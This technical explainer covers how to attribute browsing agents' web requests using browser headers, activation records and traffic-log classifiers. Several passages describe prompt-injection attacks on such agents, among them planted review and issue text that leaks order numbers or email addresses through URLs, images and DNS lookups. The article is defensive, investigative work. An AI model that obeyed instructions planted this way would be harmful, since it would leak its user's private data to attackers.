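# Distinguishing user-initiated from automatic web requests when attributing browsing agent actions

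## What causes a web request when an agent is browsing?

A browsing agent is a program in which an AI model operates a web browser for somebody, opening and reading pages, clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome are two commercial examples. The browser fetches and sends data through web requests, which are messages that either request something from a server (a page, an image) or send something to it (an order, a comment). Anyone who later wants to know what the agent did will probably start from a log of these requests.

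Most requests in a browsing agent's log don't reflect a decision by the agent. Opening one page makes the browser send dozens of requests, because the page's text, pictures, fonts and scripts are in separate files. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, a chapter in a yearly survey of millions of websites, put the 2025 median at 77 requests per page on desktop and 72 on mobile. A reader of the log therefore has to find the event that caused each request, a process called *request attribution*. A request is action-triggered if a particular click, keystroke or opened address caused it, whether a person or an agent took that action, and automatic otherwise.

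A further question is why the agent acted. An agent has a *principal*, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. It also reads a lot of text by other people, some of whom include their own instructions. *Instruction attribution* means finding the instruction or text that caused the agent's action. This question is easy to confuse with the first, because a log that is enough to answer the first often looks like a full account of what happened.

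### How a page load produces requests

A page load starts with a *navigation*, a request for a new document. MDN's *Populating the page*, an article on a reference site for web developers, lists familiar causes such as typing an address, clicking a link or submitting a form. Scripts, the small programs that come with a page, can also start a navigation without anyone clicking. WHATWG's *Navigation and session history*, the part of the HTML Standard that governs navigation, includes the script commands window.open() and location.assign() among the possible causes.

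Before sending a request, the browser looks up the server's numerical address (a DNS lookup) and sets up a connection, normally an encrypted one. If the server answers with a redirect, the browser sends a new request to the new address, and repeats this until it gets a page or an error. Chromium's *Life of a Navigation*, which documents the open-source code behind Google's Chrome, describes this chain. One click can therefore leave several navigation entries in a log. It can also leave an entry that never produces a page, because the server sent either a file to download or a response with no content.

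In Chromium's terms, a navigation ends once the browser has accepted the response and created the new document. A separate loading phase then begins, in which the browser reads the rest of the HTML, draws the page, runs its scripts and fetches the other files the page needs. Each of those fetches is a *subrequest*, a request that a page makes while it loads or runs.

The first subrequests come from the HTML itself. As the browser parses it, it finds references to style sheets (files that set fonts, colours and layout), scripts and images, and requests them. A second component, the preload scanner, reads ahead of the parser and requests important files early, so the order of entries in a log may not match the order of elements on the page. Files can also bring in other files. WHATWG's companion document on requests, the Fetch Standard, lists fonts and background images that a style sheet can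 call for, along with the small site icon that browsers show in a tab.

Later subrequests come from scripts. A script can build an address that appears nowhere in the HTML and request it long after the page seems finished. The web lesson *Networking and resource loading* explains that the preload scanner cannot find such an address in advance. This is one reason these requests arrive late. Nearly every site could make such requests, since HTTP Archive found that 98.1% of pages request at least one script file.

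Some script requests serve advertising or visitor statistics. A common method is the tracking pixel, a one-pixel-square image used only to make the browser contact a server. Other script requests happen only after a click. For example, developers may show a plain thumbnail in place of a video and have the page fetch the player and its data when somebody clicks the thumbnail. WHATWG's Fetch Standard has a table that matches page features to kinds of request, and it lists the commands fetch() and sendBeacon() in the same row. A script can use the first to load something a visitor clicked for and the second to report the visit, so the kind of request does not show whether a click caused it. The standard also defines a request flag for *user activation*, the browser's record of a recent click or key press on the page, but only navigations use it.

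HTTP Archive would class a shop's product page as an inner page rather than a home page. The median inner page loads 71 files, including 23 scripts, 13 images, 8 style sheets, 4 fonts and 3 HTML files. Because opening one page can load several HTML files, a request for HTML does not prove that anyone opened a page.

### How an agent acts on a page

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on restricting what browsing agents can do, describes the loop these agents run. The agent's software captures the current tab, for example as a screenshot together with the page's internal structure, and passes this to the language model. The model picks the next action from a fixed set, such as click, scroll or navigate, and adds the detail the action needs, such as an address or the number that identifies an element on the page. The software carries out the action in the browser and captures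 the tab again, and the loop repeats until the task is done. Each recorded command from the agent to its software is a *tool call*.

The agent uses the network only through tool calls, but the page's scripts keep running while the model chooses its next action. Their requests appear in the log between the agent's own. Some tool calls cause no request, such as scrolling through text that has already loaded.

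Tool calls alone give a poor idea of what the agent did. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on where on the screen it lands. Meng and colleagues therefore apply their restrictions to requests. A request that posts data to GitLab's address for SSH keys (credentials for remote access) adds a key to the account, whichever buttons the agent pressed to get there. This approach seems right for the operations that matter most, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves a gap because many sites send live updates over WebSockets, lasting two-way connections whose messages are hard for an outside tool to interpret.

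Automatic requests make it harder to work with requests. The example policy for Amazon in the same paper has to allow several outside hosts, including an image server and an advertising system, whatever the user's task is. A rule that allowed only requests obviously related to the task would break the page.

### Prompt injection

The model receives its principal's task and the page's content as the same kind of input, and nothing in that arrangement reliably stops it from treating a sentence on the page as an order. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that the agent will read. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a forum page. A comment deep in a long thread contains instructions for any reader asked about the page to stop and carry out certain steps instead. The paper also presents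 14,719 sample pages built to test detection. Some of the planted instructions in them are in places a human visitor never sees, such as HTML comments or hidden form fields. Others blend into the visible text and keep to the page's subject.

The attacker does not need to own the site. Meng and colleagues assume the attacker controls only the parts of a trusted site where outsiders can post, such as Amazon product reviews or the text of a GitHub issue. They analyse a demonstrated attack on OpenAI's Operator agent. The user asked the agent to look into a GitHub issue whose text contained instructions to fetch the user's private email address from another site, where the user was logged in, and send it to a domain the attacker controlled. Any *untrusted content*, meaning anything the principal did not write or vouch for, can carry such an attack.

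The security firm Trail of Bits tried several such attacks on commercial products in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. In one, the planted text told the agent to write the user's name into a web address and open it, which sent the name to whoever ran the server. In another, the text redefined the word "summarize" so that a later request for a summary would make the agent follow the attacker's steps. Where the agent could open only approved domains, the testers had it open made-up subdomains of wikipedia.org that contained the stolen data. The DNS lookup alone then leaked the data to anyone watching unencrypted traffic, before any web request went out. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products or give success rates, so the tests show that these attacks can work but not how often they do.

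Planted text often fails to steer an agent. When Meng and colleagues reran WASP, a public set of injection tests on two websites, the attacks reached their goal in fewer than 17% of attempts against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models, all from 2024 and early 2025. WASP's attacks are fixed and fairly weak, as the authors acknowledge, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. Still, these results show that finding an injection on a page the agent read isn't enough to establish that the injection caused the agent's next action.

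Checking a request against a policy also doesn't show what caused it. When an agent reads untrusted text and then sends a request, Meng and colleagues' system checks whether the policy permits the request, but they state that it does not track whether the text influenced the request. In their trial on GitLab, the system blocked all 12 attacks, but these were scripts standing in for a hijacked agent, and each needed an action that the policy forbade. If an injected instruction told the agent to post a comment and the session's policy allowed comments, the system would let the request through.

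### An example log

We use one invented example throughout. A user has signed in to a shop and asks an agent to summarise the reviews at shop.example/kettle. The page also shows the number of the user's latest order. One review, by a stranger, contains planted instructions to open a certain address at helper.example with the order number in it, and to include in the answer an image whose address contains the same number. The agent follows both instructions. The log below is cut down to eight rows.

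| Row | Request | Triggering event | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The agent opens shop.example/kettle | The agent's tool call | The user |
| R2 | The page loads its style sheet | None (automatic) | None |
| R3 | A script loads an advertising pixel | None (automatic) | None |
| R4 | A script posts "product viewed" | None (automatic) | None |
| R5 | A script fetches further reviews | The agent's click on "more reviews" | The user |
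| R6 | The agent opens helper.example with the order number in the address | The agent's tool call | The stranger's review |
| R7 | That page loads its logo | None (automatic) | None |
| R8 | The chat window loads an image from the agent's answer, with the order number in its address | None (automatic) | The stranger's review |

R1, R5 and R6 are action-triggered, and the other five rows are automatic. This classification depends on how far back causes are traced. R2, the request for the style sheet, would not exist without R1, so in that sense the agent caused it too. By the convention used here, opening an address triggers the request for the document at that address, and requests for files that the document then loads are automatic.

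R5 is harder to classify than the other requests. A script sent it, just as a script sent R3 and R4, but R5 differs because it followed a click. Classifying every script request as automatic would therefore miss one of the agent's three actions.

Sorting the requests by the source of the instruction gives different groups. R1 and R5 trace back to the user, and R6 and R8 to the stranger's review. The remaining rows don't trace back to any instruction to the agent. They happened because the browser ran code written by web developers at the shop and at helper.example. R7 is one of these rows. It followed from R6, so it wouldn't be in the log without the review, but nobody told the agent to fetch a logo.

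R6 is now in a different group. The first sorting put it with R1, since both are navigations triggered by the same kind of tool call. Even a perfect account of which event caused R6 ("the agent opened this address") would be equally true of R1. The order number in R6's address may look suspicious, but ordinary parcel-tracking links also contain order numbers.

R8 could lead to the opposite mistake. The chat window sent it to load an image in the agent's answer, as it would for any other image, without a click or an opened address. An investigator who discarded automatic requests as noise would also discard R8, even though it sent the order number to the image's server, as the review demanded. The agent's action was writing the answer, which has no web request of its own among the eight rows.

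Attributing R5 to the user takes some judgement. The user never mentioned a "more reviews" button, but did ask for a summary of the reviews, and reading more of them is a reasonable way to produce one. An agent may also take steps that nobody asked for. Meng and colleagues found that an agent barred from opening a site directly could search for it and click the result.

### What "user-initiated" can mean

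People who sort logs often label the action-triggered requests "user-initiated". With an agent at work, the phrase covers at least three different claims.

In its narrowest sense, "user-initiated" means that a person clicked or typed. Browser standards were written around this meaning. WHATWG distinguishes three kinds of navigation: those the user starts through the browser's own controls, such as the address bar, those the user starts by activating an element on the page, and those the user did not start. A click counts only if its event is marked as trusted, which excludes clicks faked by a page's script. There is no separate category for a click that a program makes at someone's request. The user in the example only typed a task into a chat window, so no row of the log is user-initiated in this sense, regardless of what the browser may have recorded about R5.

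More loosely, the phrase covers whatever the agent does while working for the user, including R1, R5 and R6. This reading is appealing because browsers have long relied on something like it. Chromium treats navigations that begin in the browser's own process as more trustworthy than those that begin in the process that runs the page, because the first kind usually follow from something the user did and an attacker may control the second. When an agent is browsing, a navigation that begins in the browser's process is less likely to follow from something the user did. Depending on how the agent's software opens addresses, R6 could begin in that process with an address that a stranger composed.

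The third claim is that the person asked for the act, or for something that the act reasonably serves. Only R1 and R5 meet this condition. People generally want to know this after an incident, but neither a trusted click nor a tool call can establish what the person instructed. R6 is user-initiated if the agent's actions count as the user's, but not under the other two readings.

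## What does a browser record about how a request began?

A browser keeps several records of how a request began, none of them designed for investigating agents. The browser sends some with the request as headers, which are short labelled lines that the server can store. Others exist only inside the browser and are lost unless a tool saves them while the page is open.

### The Fetch Metadata headers

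Browsers describe the circumstances of a request in four headers, known together as Fetch Metadata. *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), a working draft from the web standards body W3C, explains that these headers let a server refuse an implausible request before processing it. For example, a bank would not expect an image element to call its address for transferring money, so it can refuse any request to that address that is labelled as an image load.

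Sec-Fetch-Dest gives the intended use of the response, such as "image", "style", "document" for a page in a tab, or "iframe" for a page embedded in another. The value is "empty" for data that a script requests with fetch(). Sec-Fetch-Mode gives the request's mode, which sets the security rules for requests from one site to another. Navigations have the mode "navigate", most images and style sheets have "no-cors", and fetch() uses "cors" unless the script sets another mode.

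The Sec-Fetch-Site header records how the origin that issued a request relates to the origin that receives it. An origin is a protocol, host and port, such as https://shop.example. The browser starts with the value "same-origin" and checks every address in the redirect chain. It changes the value to "same-site" if it finds a different origin under the same registered domain, and to "cross-site" if it finds a different site. A request from example.com that is redirected through example.net back to example.com is therefore labeled "cross-site".

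The header has a fourth value, "none", for navigations that a user starts through the browser itself, such as by typing an address or choosing a bookmark. No website is responsible for these, and W3C thinks servers can reasonably trust them because "they somehow represent a user's direct intent". W3C acknowledges in the draft that this category is poorly defined and leaves browser makers to decide what belongs in it. When Chromium's developers announced that they would ship the headers, they named differences between browsers as the biggest risk and gave typed navigations as an example of behavior that shared tests can't easily check.

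The Sec-Fetch-User header seems most useful for attribution. The browser sends it only with navigations that have user activation, always with the value "?1", meaning yes. MDN's *Sec-Fetch-User* notes that the browser must omit the header in every other case, so a server can't use its absence to distinguish a navigation without activation from a request to which the header never applied.

A page's scripts can't change any of the four headers, because browsers reserve names beginning with "Sec-", but a program that isn't a browser can set them to anything. Browsers send the headers only to addresses they consider trustworthy, which in practice mostly means encrypted ones. A request over plain HTTP will usually have none of the four, whatever caused it.

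The W3C draft suggests that a browser could give a request from an extension the value "same-origin" if the extension has permission to access the site. A background request to the shop from an agent running as an extension could then look as if the shop's own page had sent it. The draft also suggests giving such requests a recognisable Origin header, a separate header that names where a request came from, but it only encourages browser makers to follow these suggestions.

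### User activation

Browsers track user activation to stop pages from annoying people, for instance by opening pop-ups or making a phone vibrate when nobody has touched the page. The *User interaction* section of WHATWG's HTML Standard defines activation using the time *t₀* of the last activating input in a window and a fixed duration *d*. At time *t*, the window has *sticky activation* if *t* ≥ *t₀*, meaning that someone has interacted with the page at some point, and *transient activation* if *t₀* ≤ *t* < *t₀* + *d*, meaning that they did so recently. Sec-Fetch-User depends on transient activation.

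The standard expects *d* to be at most a few seconds, so that a user can still see the connection between a click and its effect. The blog post *Browser Basics User Gestures* (Eric, 2020) gives Chrome's value as five seconds, last checked in June 2025. In *increase transient activation duration to 5s*, Rousso (2022) proposed the same value for WebKit, Safari's engine, to match other browsers, and the WebKit project marked the change as done. According to WebKit's *The User Activation API*, each engine can choose its own duration, and pages can't observe the timer directly.

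According to MDN's *Transient activation*, pressing a mouse button, lifting a finger from the screen and pressing most keys activate a page, but moving the mouse or turning its wheel does not. Chrome for Developers' *Making user activation consistent across APIs* says that swiping does not activate a page either. An agent that scrolls through a long page with the mouse wheel therefore doesn't activate it, even though the scrolling may cause the page to load more content.

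A click inside an embedded frame also activates every page that contains the frame, and any frames nested inside it that share its origin. A click on an advertisement can thus activate the shop page that displays it.

Some browser functions use up activation. After a page calls window.open(), for example, the browser sets *t₀* to minus infinity for the page and all its frames. This ends transient activation immediately but leaves sticky activation in place. An ordinary fetch() doesn't use up activation, so scripts can make any number of requests after one click, and the activation can still be available for a navigation.

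### Initiator records and call stacks

Developer tools and much automation software observe and control Chrome through its DevTools Protocol. In the protocol, each request has an *initiator* field, where the browser records what issued the request. The initiator's type is "parser" if the request came from the page's HTML, "script" if running code sent it, and "other" for cases such as an address opened from outside the page. A few more types cover special cases.

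For a script request, the initiator can include a *call stack*, a list of the functions that were running when the request went out, with the file and line of each. If the shop attaches a function called loadReviews to its "more reviews" button, the stack for R5, the request for further reviews, should contain loadReviews. The stack for R4, the "product viewed" report, should instead contain whatever function the shop runs when the page opens. Someone who knows the shop's code could use this difference to tell apart two requests that otherwise look the same.

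But call stacks can be incomplete. If a click makes the page start a timer and the timer's code sends the request, the ordinary stack begins at the timer. Chrome can link it to the earlier stack, but only if the recording tool had already turned this feature on. Stacks can also be harder to interpret because site owners often compress their code, which replaces names such as loadReviews with single letters.

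Even a complete stack shows which code ran but not which event triggered it. The shop's code might call loadReviews when someone clicks the button or when someone scrolls near the end of the list. To tell which happened, an investigator would also need a record of the input events.

### Prefetches and service workers

Browsers sometimes request a page before anyone opens it, so that it will appear faster if someone does. This is a *prefetch*, and current browsers mark it with another header, Sec-Purpose, whose value begins with "prefetch". Some older browser versions use different header names. Without such a header, a prefetched page can look like one the agent chose to open. In Chrome, a site can be set up to trigger a prefetch when the pointer rests on a link, so an agent may cause one by moving the pointer.

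Deleting all prefetches from the log would still be a mistake. If the agent clicks a prefetched link, the browser can show the copy it already has without sending a new request for the page. The only log entry for that page is then the prefetch, which the browser sent before the click.

A *service worker*, a script that a site installs in the browser, can leave a larger gap. It runs separately from the site's pages and can intercept their requests. If it answers a request from stored data, the agent's click produces no network traffic. It may also send its own request, and the initiator record then points to the worker's code instead of the button or link on the page. Service workers can run even when no page from the site is open, for instance to handle a push notification. To avoid missing the worker's requests, a tool has to observe them as well as the page's.

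### Expected values for the example log

The table gives the expected values for R1 to R7 in the log of the kettle page. These values apply if connections are encrypted, the advertising pixel comes from another company, and the shop uses fetch() for both R4 and R5. They also depend on the agent's software opening addresses with a browser command that the browser treats like a typed address.

| Row | Sec-Fetch-Site | Sec-Fetch-Mode | Sec-Fetch-Dest | Sec-Fetch-User | Initiator type |
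|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: agent opens the kettle page | none | navigate | document | ?1 or absent | other |
| R2: style sheet | same-origin | no-cors | style | absent | parser |
| R3: advertising pixel | cross-site | no-cors | image | absent | script |
| R4: "product viewed" report | same-origin | cors | empty | absent | script |
| R5: further reviews after a click | same-origin | cors | empty | absent | script |
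| R6: agent opens helper.example | none | navigate | document | ?1 or absent | other |
| R7: logo on helper.example | same-origin | no-cors | image | absent | parser |

Sec-Fetch-User is uncertain for R1 and R6 because it depends on whether the browser treats the software's command as a user action. The other values follow from the definitions, given the assumptions. If the shop sent R4 with sendBeacon() instead of fetch(), its mode could be "no-cors".

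R1 and R6 have the same values, and "none" is particularly misleading for R6. It means that no website was responsible for the navigation, but the address came from a stranger's review on shop.example. W3C's reason for trusting such navigations doesn't hold here, because the agent, not the user, entered the address.

If the agent had clicked a link in the review to reach helper.example, Sec-Fetch-Site would be "cross-site", which would at least show the server that another site was involved. Copying the link and opening it directly removes this clue because the value is then "none". A redirect wouldn't restore it, since W3C recommends keeping "none" through redirects so that short links pasted into the address bar work normally.

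### Why Sec-Fetch-User is a poor test for clicks

R4 and R5 have the same four header values, although only R5 followed a click. Sec-Fetch-User is absent from both because neither is a navigation. Its absence therefore doesn't show that a request was automatic.

This limit was deliberate. W3C says it might be reasonable to extend the header to other requests in future, but this would need convincing uses and an agreed definition of activation for each kind of request. Until then, an investigator who counts only requests with "?1" as actions will miss R5, as well as any comments posted, messages deleted or settings changed through script requests. Such actions may matter more than the pages the agent opened.

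The Sec-Fetch-User header can also be present when nobody meant to open the page. A conformance test shared by browser makers, web-platform-tests' *HTTP headers on request for HTML "a" element navigation*, covers this case. In the test, a script creates a link and calls its click() function. To pass, a browser must send the header with the value "?1" if there is user activation and omit it otherwise, although a script does the clicking in both cases. Firefox's copy of the test has a notice that 13 of its cases are expected to have issues, so the test is better evidence of the intended behaviour than of what every browser does.

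In the shop example, the agent could click "more reviews", and four seconds later a script could create a link to an advertiser's page and click it. A browser with a five-second limit would send that navigation with "?1", even though neither the user nor the agent chose the advertiser's page.

The header can also be missing when the agent did cause the navigation. If a script waits six seconds for a server's reply before opening the page that the agent clicked for, the activation will have expired and the browser will not send the header. Eric describes activation as a weak protection that sometimes grants a privilege wrongly and sometimes blocks an action unexpectedly. Attribution is prone to the same two errors because the browser checks only whether some input was recent, not whether it caused the navigation.

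### Clicks made by software

An event property called isTrusted distinguishes trusted clicks from those faked by a page's script. Only trusted events create activation, and WHATWG requires click() to produce an untrusted event. A script can therefore click a link, but this doesn't create activation. The script can still benefit from activation created by earlier input, as the test above illustrates.

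Automation software can send a mouse press through the browser's input system or run click() inside the page. In a browser test available on Searchfox, an online index of source code, a testing tool clicks the body of a page. The test passes only if the page has no activation before the click and both kinds of activation afterwards. Since only trusted events create activation, the browser must be treating the tool's click as trusted.

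Research on agents is consistent with this. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation library. They report that agents working this way generate trusted events, and that popular agent tools such as Browser Use and Skyvern send their actions by the same or a nearly identical route. However, they also describe Playwright's actions as programmatic calls to the page, which sounds more like click(), so the browser test is clearer evidence. They could still recognise agents by their missing mouse movements, but request logs don't record those.

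The next table compares what happens when different kinds of click activate an ordinary link.

| Kind of click | isTrusted | Creates activation | Sec-Fetch-User on the navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person clicks | true | yes | ?1 |
| Software clicks through the browser's input system | true | yes | ?1 |
| A script calls click(), with no recent input | false | no | absent |
| A script calls click() soon after other input | false | no | ?1 |

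In these fields, an agent's click looks the same as a person's if it goes through the browser's input system, which seems to be the common case for agents built on Playwright. If the agent's software calls click() instead, the two clicks differ, but the header shows the difference only if the page has no activation left from earlier input. The event's isTrusted value would show the difference either way, but the browser doesn't send it with the request.

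Chrome's DevTools Protocol is a further exception because it lets a controlling program run a script as though a user had started it. The script can then have user activation without any click, trusted or not. An investigator therefore has to know which commands the agent's software uses, not just which browser it uses.

Opening an address is simpler than clicking, because there is no input event in the page to examine. The header the server receives depends on how the software opens the address. A browser-level command will probably produce "none", as in the table for the kettle page. If the software instead runs a script in the open page that changes the page's address, the browser treats the open page as the source, and R6 would arrive as "cross-site". Two agents following the same planted instruction could therefore send different headers.

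Developers who test agents can reduce some of this ambiguity with an optional automation command, defined by WHATWG, that uses up a page's activation and reports whether there was any. They could run it after each of the agent's clicks, once the page had responded, so that a later "?1" couldn't be left over from that click. This would also block some legitimate behaviour, such as a pop-up that the page opens after a delay, so the command suits experiments better than everyday use.

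### Checking a request against what the user saw

Binder and NAB, two early security systems for identifying requests that a person meant to send, treated network traffic as intended if it followed soon after a key press or mouse click. In *Using Context and Interactions to Verify User-Intended Network Requests*, Shuang, Wong and Lie (2020) criticize both systems for ignoring the content of the traffic. Malicious software could wait until the user was typing and then send anything. Sec-Fetch-User has much the same weakness, since any recent input is enough.

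Genuine input can also produce a request that the user didn't want. In one attack that Shuang and colleagues describe, a user types 100 into a payment form, but malicious software hides the last zero. The user sees 10 and types another zero, so the screen shows 100 but the form sends 1000.

Their solution, Verified Intention (VInt), compares the request with what was on the screen. It takes screenshots at random moments while the user fills in a form, checks that the page looks as the website meant it to, and reads the values the user typed. It then approves the request only if it contains those values. In a trial on 119 web pages, VInt was right in 98.2% of cases when judging whether two page images differed in meaning. All 15 errors were false alarms, caused by things like foreign-language text and mixed font sizes. This figure measures how well VInt compares pages, but the trial didn't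 ask anyone what they had meant to do.

Shuang, Zhao and Lie (2023) present *vWitness*, a more elaborate successor to VInt. They assume that malicious software controls the user's operating system, including the browser, so they run the checker outside it, in a protected part of the same computer. For each protected page, the website specifies how the page should look, where users can type and how the final request should follow from what they typed.

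While the user works, vWitness captures the screen about four times a second, at random intervals so that an attacker can't predict them. Neural networks compare the text and images with the specification, allowing for small differences in how computers display them. The system accepts a typed value only if it appears at the cursor or another sign of focus, on the theory that people notice mistakes there. It also checks that a physical keyboard or mouse was active at the time. If the final request matches the values on the screen, vWitness signs it with a cryptographic key, and the website can verify the signature.

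Shuang and colleagues report that vWitness validates pages and interactions with 99.97% accuracy, with an average delay of 197 milliseconds per session on a computer with a graphics processor. They also say it works with ten times as many pages as earlier proposals. It can't handle advertisements, videos or file uploads, and it doesn't support buttons as a form of input. Websites have to prepare each page in advance, which is feasible for a bank's transfer form but not for the whole web.

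Neither system would help much in the kettle example. VInt does not check background script requests such as R5. R6 came from the agent opening an address rather than from a filled-in form, so the page would have no typed values to compare it with.

vWitness would probably reject text that an agent enters in a protected form. An agent that types through the browser's software doesn't use the physical keyboard, so vWitness would detect text without matching hardware activity. It would reject a payment the user asked the agent to make for the same reason it rejects one forged by malicious software.

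A developer could change vWitness to accept the agent's input as the user's. The signature would then show that the request matched what the agent saw and typed. But Shuang and colleagues assume a trustworthy user who always enters what they intend, and their system cannot check this. If an agent followed an instruction in a review and copied an order number into a form, it would pass every test, because the number in the request would match the one on the screen.

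## How can requests be sorted when only traffic logs remain?

The browser's own records are often gone by the time anyone investigates an incident. Investigators may have only a log made elsewhere, for example by a company's web proxy (a server that relays its staff's web traffic) or an internet provider's monitoring equipment. Such a log usually gives the time and address of each request, the browser's description of itself, and the Referer header (the standard's misspelling of "referrer"), which identifies the page the request came from. Some logs also include the status, type and size of each response.

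Researchers have mainly sorted these logs either by linking requests into trees through their referrers or by training a classifier to recognise the requests that users caused. They developed both methods using data from people's browsing, at a time when much of the web was unencrypted.

### Trees built from referrers

Meiss, Duncan and colleagues (2009), in *What's in a Session*, logged nearly 408 million web requests from 1,083 devices in a student dormitory at Indiana University over two months in 2008. To find the page requests, they used the file extension in each address to filter out images, style sheets, scripts and similar files. They also removed rapid duplicates and users with almost no activity, which left about 29.8 million page requests from 967 users. *Agents, Bookmarks and Clicks* (Meiss, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2010) reports 29,494,409 page requests for the same recordings,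 or about 7% of all requests.

Meiss and colleagues sorted the requests by file extension, a method they call imprecise. It can, for example, mistake an advertisement in an embedded HTML frame for a page. In the next step, they used trees to group each user's page requests into sessions.

They had first tried to end a session after five minutes without a request. This gave plausible results, with an average of 520 sessions per user, but every other time limit gave different results and none stood out as the right one. The time between a user's page requests varied so widely that no pause was long enough to mark a clear break. They therefore turned to referrers. For each request to an address *u* with referrer *r*, their algorithm does one of three things:

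1. If *r* is empty, it starts a new session with *u* as the root.
2. If *r* already belongs to a session, it attaches *u* to the session in which *r* was most recently requested.
3. If *r* is not empty but belongs to no session, it starts a new session with *r* as the root and *u* below it.

A person with several tabs open can have several of these sessions at once. For a typical user, the average session had about six page requests and went about three pages deep.

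Suppose an investigator ran this algorithm on every request in the kettle log, without filtering by file extension. The agent opened R1 (the kettle page) by its address, so R1 would have no referrer and become a root, with R2 to R5 below it. R6, the visit to helper.example, would start a second tree, with its logo, R7, below it. The roots would correctly match the two addresses that the agent opened. But R5, the reviews that the agent clicked for, would be next to R4, the automatic "product viewed" report, and nothing in the tree would distinguish them.

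The trees would also separate R6 from the review that led to it. Meiss and colleagues assume that an empty referrer means the user chose a bookmark, typed an address or followed a link from another program, but an agent that copies an address out of a stranger's review and opens it also leaves an empty referrer. If the address of R8, the image in the agent's answer, ended in ".png", filtering by extension first would delete the request that sent the order number to the image's server.

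### Classifiers trained on browsing histories

Vassio, Drago and colleagues (2018), in *You, the Web and Your Device*, trained software on labelled examples to distinguish user actions from automatic requests. They collected three months of browsing history from ten volunteers and recorded the same people's traffic on a campus network. The histories listed more than 12,000 page visits, and the traffic contained over 600,000 requests. They matched the two by address and time and labelled the matching requests as user actions. If a visit involved redirects, they labelled the last request in the chain that appeared in both records. About 2% of the requests were user actions.

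The classifier uses 17 features of each request. Several come from referrers, such as the number of "children", or later requests that name this one as their referrer. Others include the time since the previous request, the response's content type, size and status, the length of the address, and whether the address contains terms linked to advertising. The number of children was by far the most informative feature, followed by the content type. This makes sense because opening a page normally makes the browser fetch many other files, while an image makes it fetch none.

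Vassio and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier with a set of rules written by hand by other researchers. In the table, *precision* is the share of flagged requests that were user actions, and *recall* is the share of user actions that the method flagged.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.6% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 99.6% | 89.1% | 94.3% |
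| Neural network | 99.4% | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| Hand-written rules | 98.8% | 71.1% | 87.0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hand-written rules, which were developed on a smaller, artificial set of traffic. After training on seven or more volunteers, the classifiers scored above 90% for the remaining volunteers on a measure that combines precision and recall. The decision tree also did well on smartphone traffic, with precision between 89% and 94% in four apps, but the researchers produced that traffic by opening the pages themselves and waiting for each to load fully.

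The classifier learned to find page visits. A browsing history has an entry for each page opened, but a click that loads more reviews into the same page normally adds none. Labels made this way would count R5 as automatic, and a classifier that flagged it as user-initiated would be marked wrong. The recall of about 90% therefore doesn't apply to clicks in general, and still less to the comments, purchases and deletions that pages send through scripts.

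### Why high accuracy can mislead

All four methods have an accuracy of almost 99% or more, yet 29% of the requests that the hand-written rules flagged as user actions were automatic. Accuracy can be high despite these errors because user actions are rare. A program that labelled every request "automatic" would be right about 98% of the time without finding any user actions.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 requests are user actions and the other 9,800 are automatic. A classifier that is right 98% of the time on each class correctly flags 196 of the user actions. It also wrongly flags 2% of the automatic requests, or 196, so half of its 392 flags are wrong.

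In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are actions, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of automatic requests wrongly flagged, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Based on the published figures, the decision tree must have wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of automatic requests. That is a tenth of the error rate of the classifier in the illustration, which is why most of the decision tree's flags were right.

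Precision also falls as pages grow more complex, because user actions make up a smaller share of requests. When Vassio and colleagues applied the decision tree to 64 billion requests from about 25,000 European households, the share it labelled as user actions fell from nearly 2% in 2013 to under 1.4% in 2016. If user actions were 1.4% of requests, only 41% of the requests flagged by the classifier in the illustration would be user actions. For the decision tree, the figure would still be about 87% if its error rates stayed the same. HTTP Archive's 2025 median of 77 requests per desktop page suggests a similar share of user actions today, about 1.3%, if each page load counts as one action.

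Later work doesn't always report enough to judge how well the method performs. Morichetta, Trevisan and Vassio (2019), in *Characterizing web pornography consumption from passive measurements*, reused the method on three years of provider logs and described it as having an accuracy of over 98%. A program that labelled every request as automatic would score about the same. Given the earlier results, the classifier was probably much better than that, but the accuracy alone doesn't show it.

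### Encryption

Both methods need addresses and referrers, and encryption hides these from anyone watching the network. Vassio and colleagues could analyse only unencrypted requests. By the end of their recordings in June 2016, about 45% of the downloaded data was encrypted. Morichetta and colleagues used data only up to March 2017, just before the first large company in the industry they were studying switched to encryption.

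Missing data can also look like a change in behaviour. In the household logs, people seemed to visit fewer pages per session in 2016 than in 2013. To imitate the spread of encryption, Vassio and colleagues removed popular sites from the 2013 data until about 45% of user actions were gone. The result closely resembled the 2016 data, so the apparent change was probably an effect of encryption. An investigator who compares an agent's visible traffic before and after an incident could also mistake missing data for a change in the agent's behaviour.

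Traffic logs still show when each request was made. In *Identifying User Actions from HTTP(S) Traffic* (2016), Rizothanasis, Carlsson and Mahanti tested how well this timing identifies user actions. They simulated a user with a script that clicked links and opened new pages, pausing for 20 seconds on average. Each recording had 500 such actions and an average of 29,506 requests. A simple rule that flagged any request made more than two seconds after the previous one found 404 of the 500 actions and wrongly flagged 276 other requests. When they added rules about repeated requests, very short gaps and content type, the method found about 415 actions with 35 false flags. Using referrers alone did much worse, with a precision of 27% and a recall of 71%.

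To simulate encrypted traffic, Rizothanasis and colleagues also tried using only when the browser opened new connections. This method found about 220 of the 500 actions, and slightly more than half of its flags were correct. They did better by also using packet sizes to guess when the browser sent further requests over an open connection. They left encrypted sites out of the test to keep the comparison fair, so these results are estimates of what an observer of encrypted traffic could do. Browsers now commonly send many requests at once over a single connection, which probably makes both techniques less effective.

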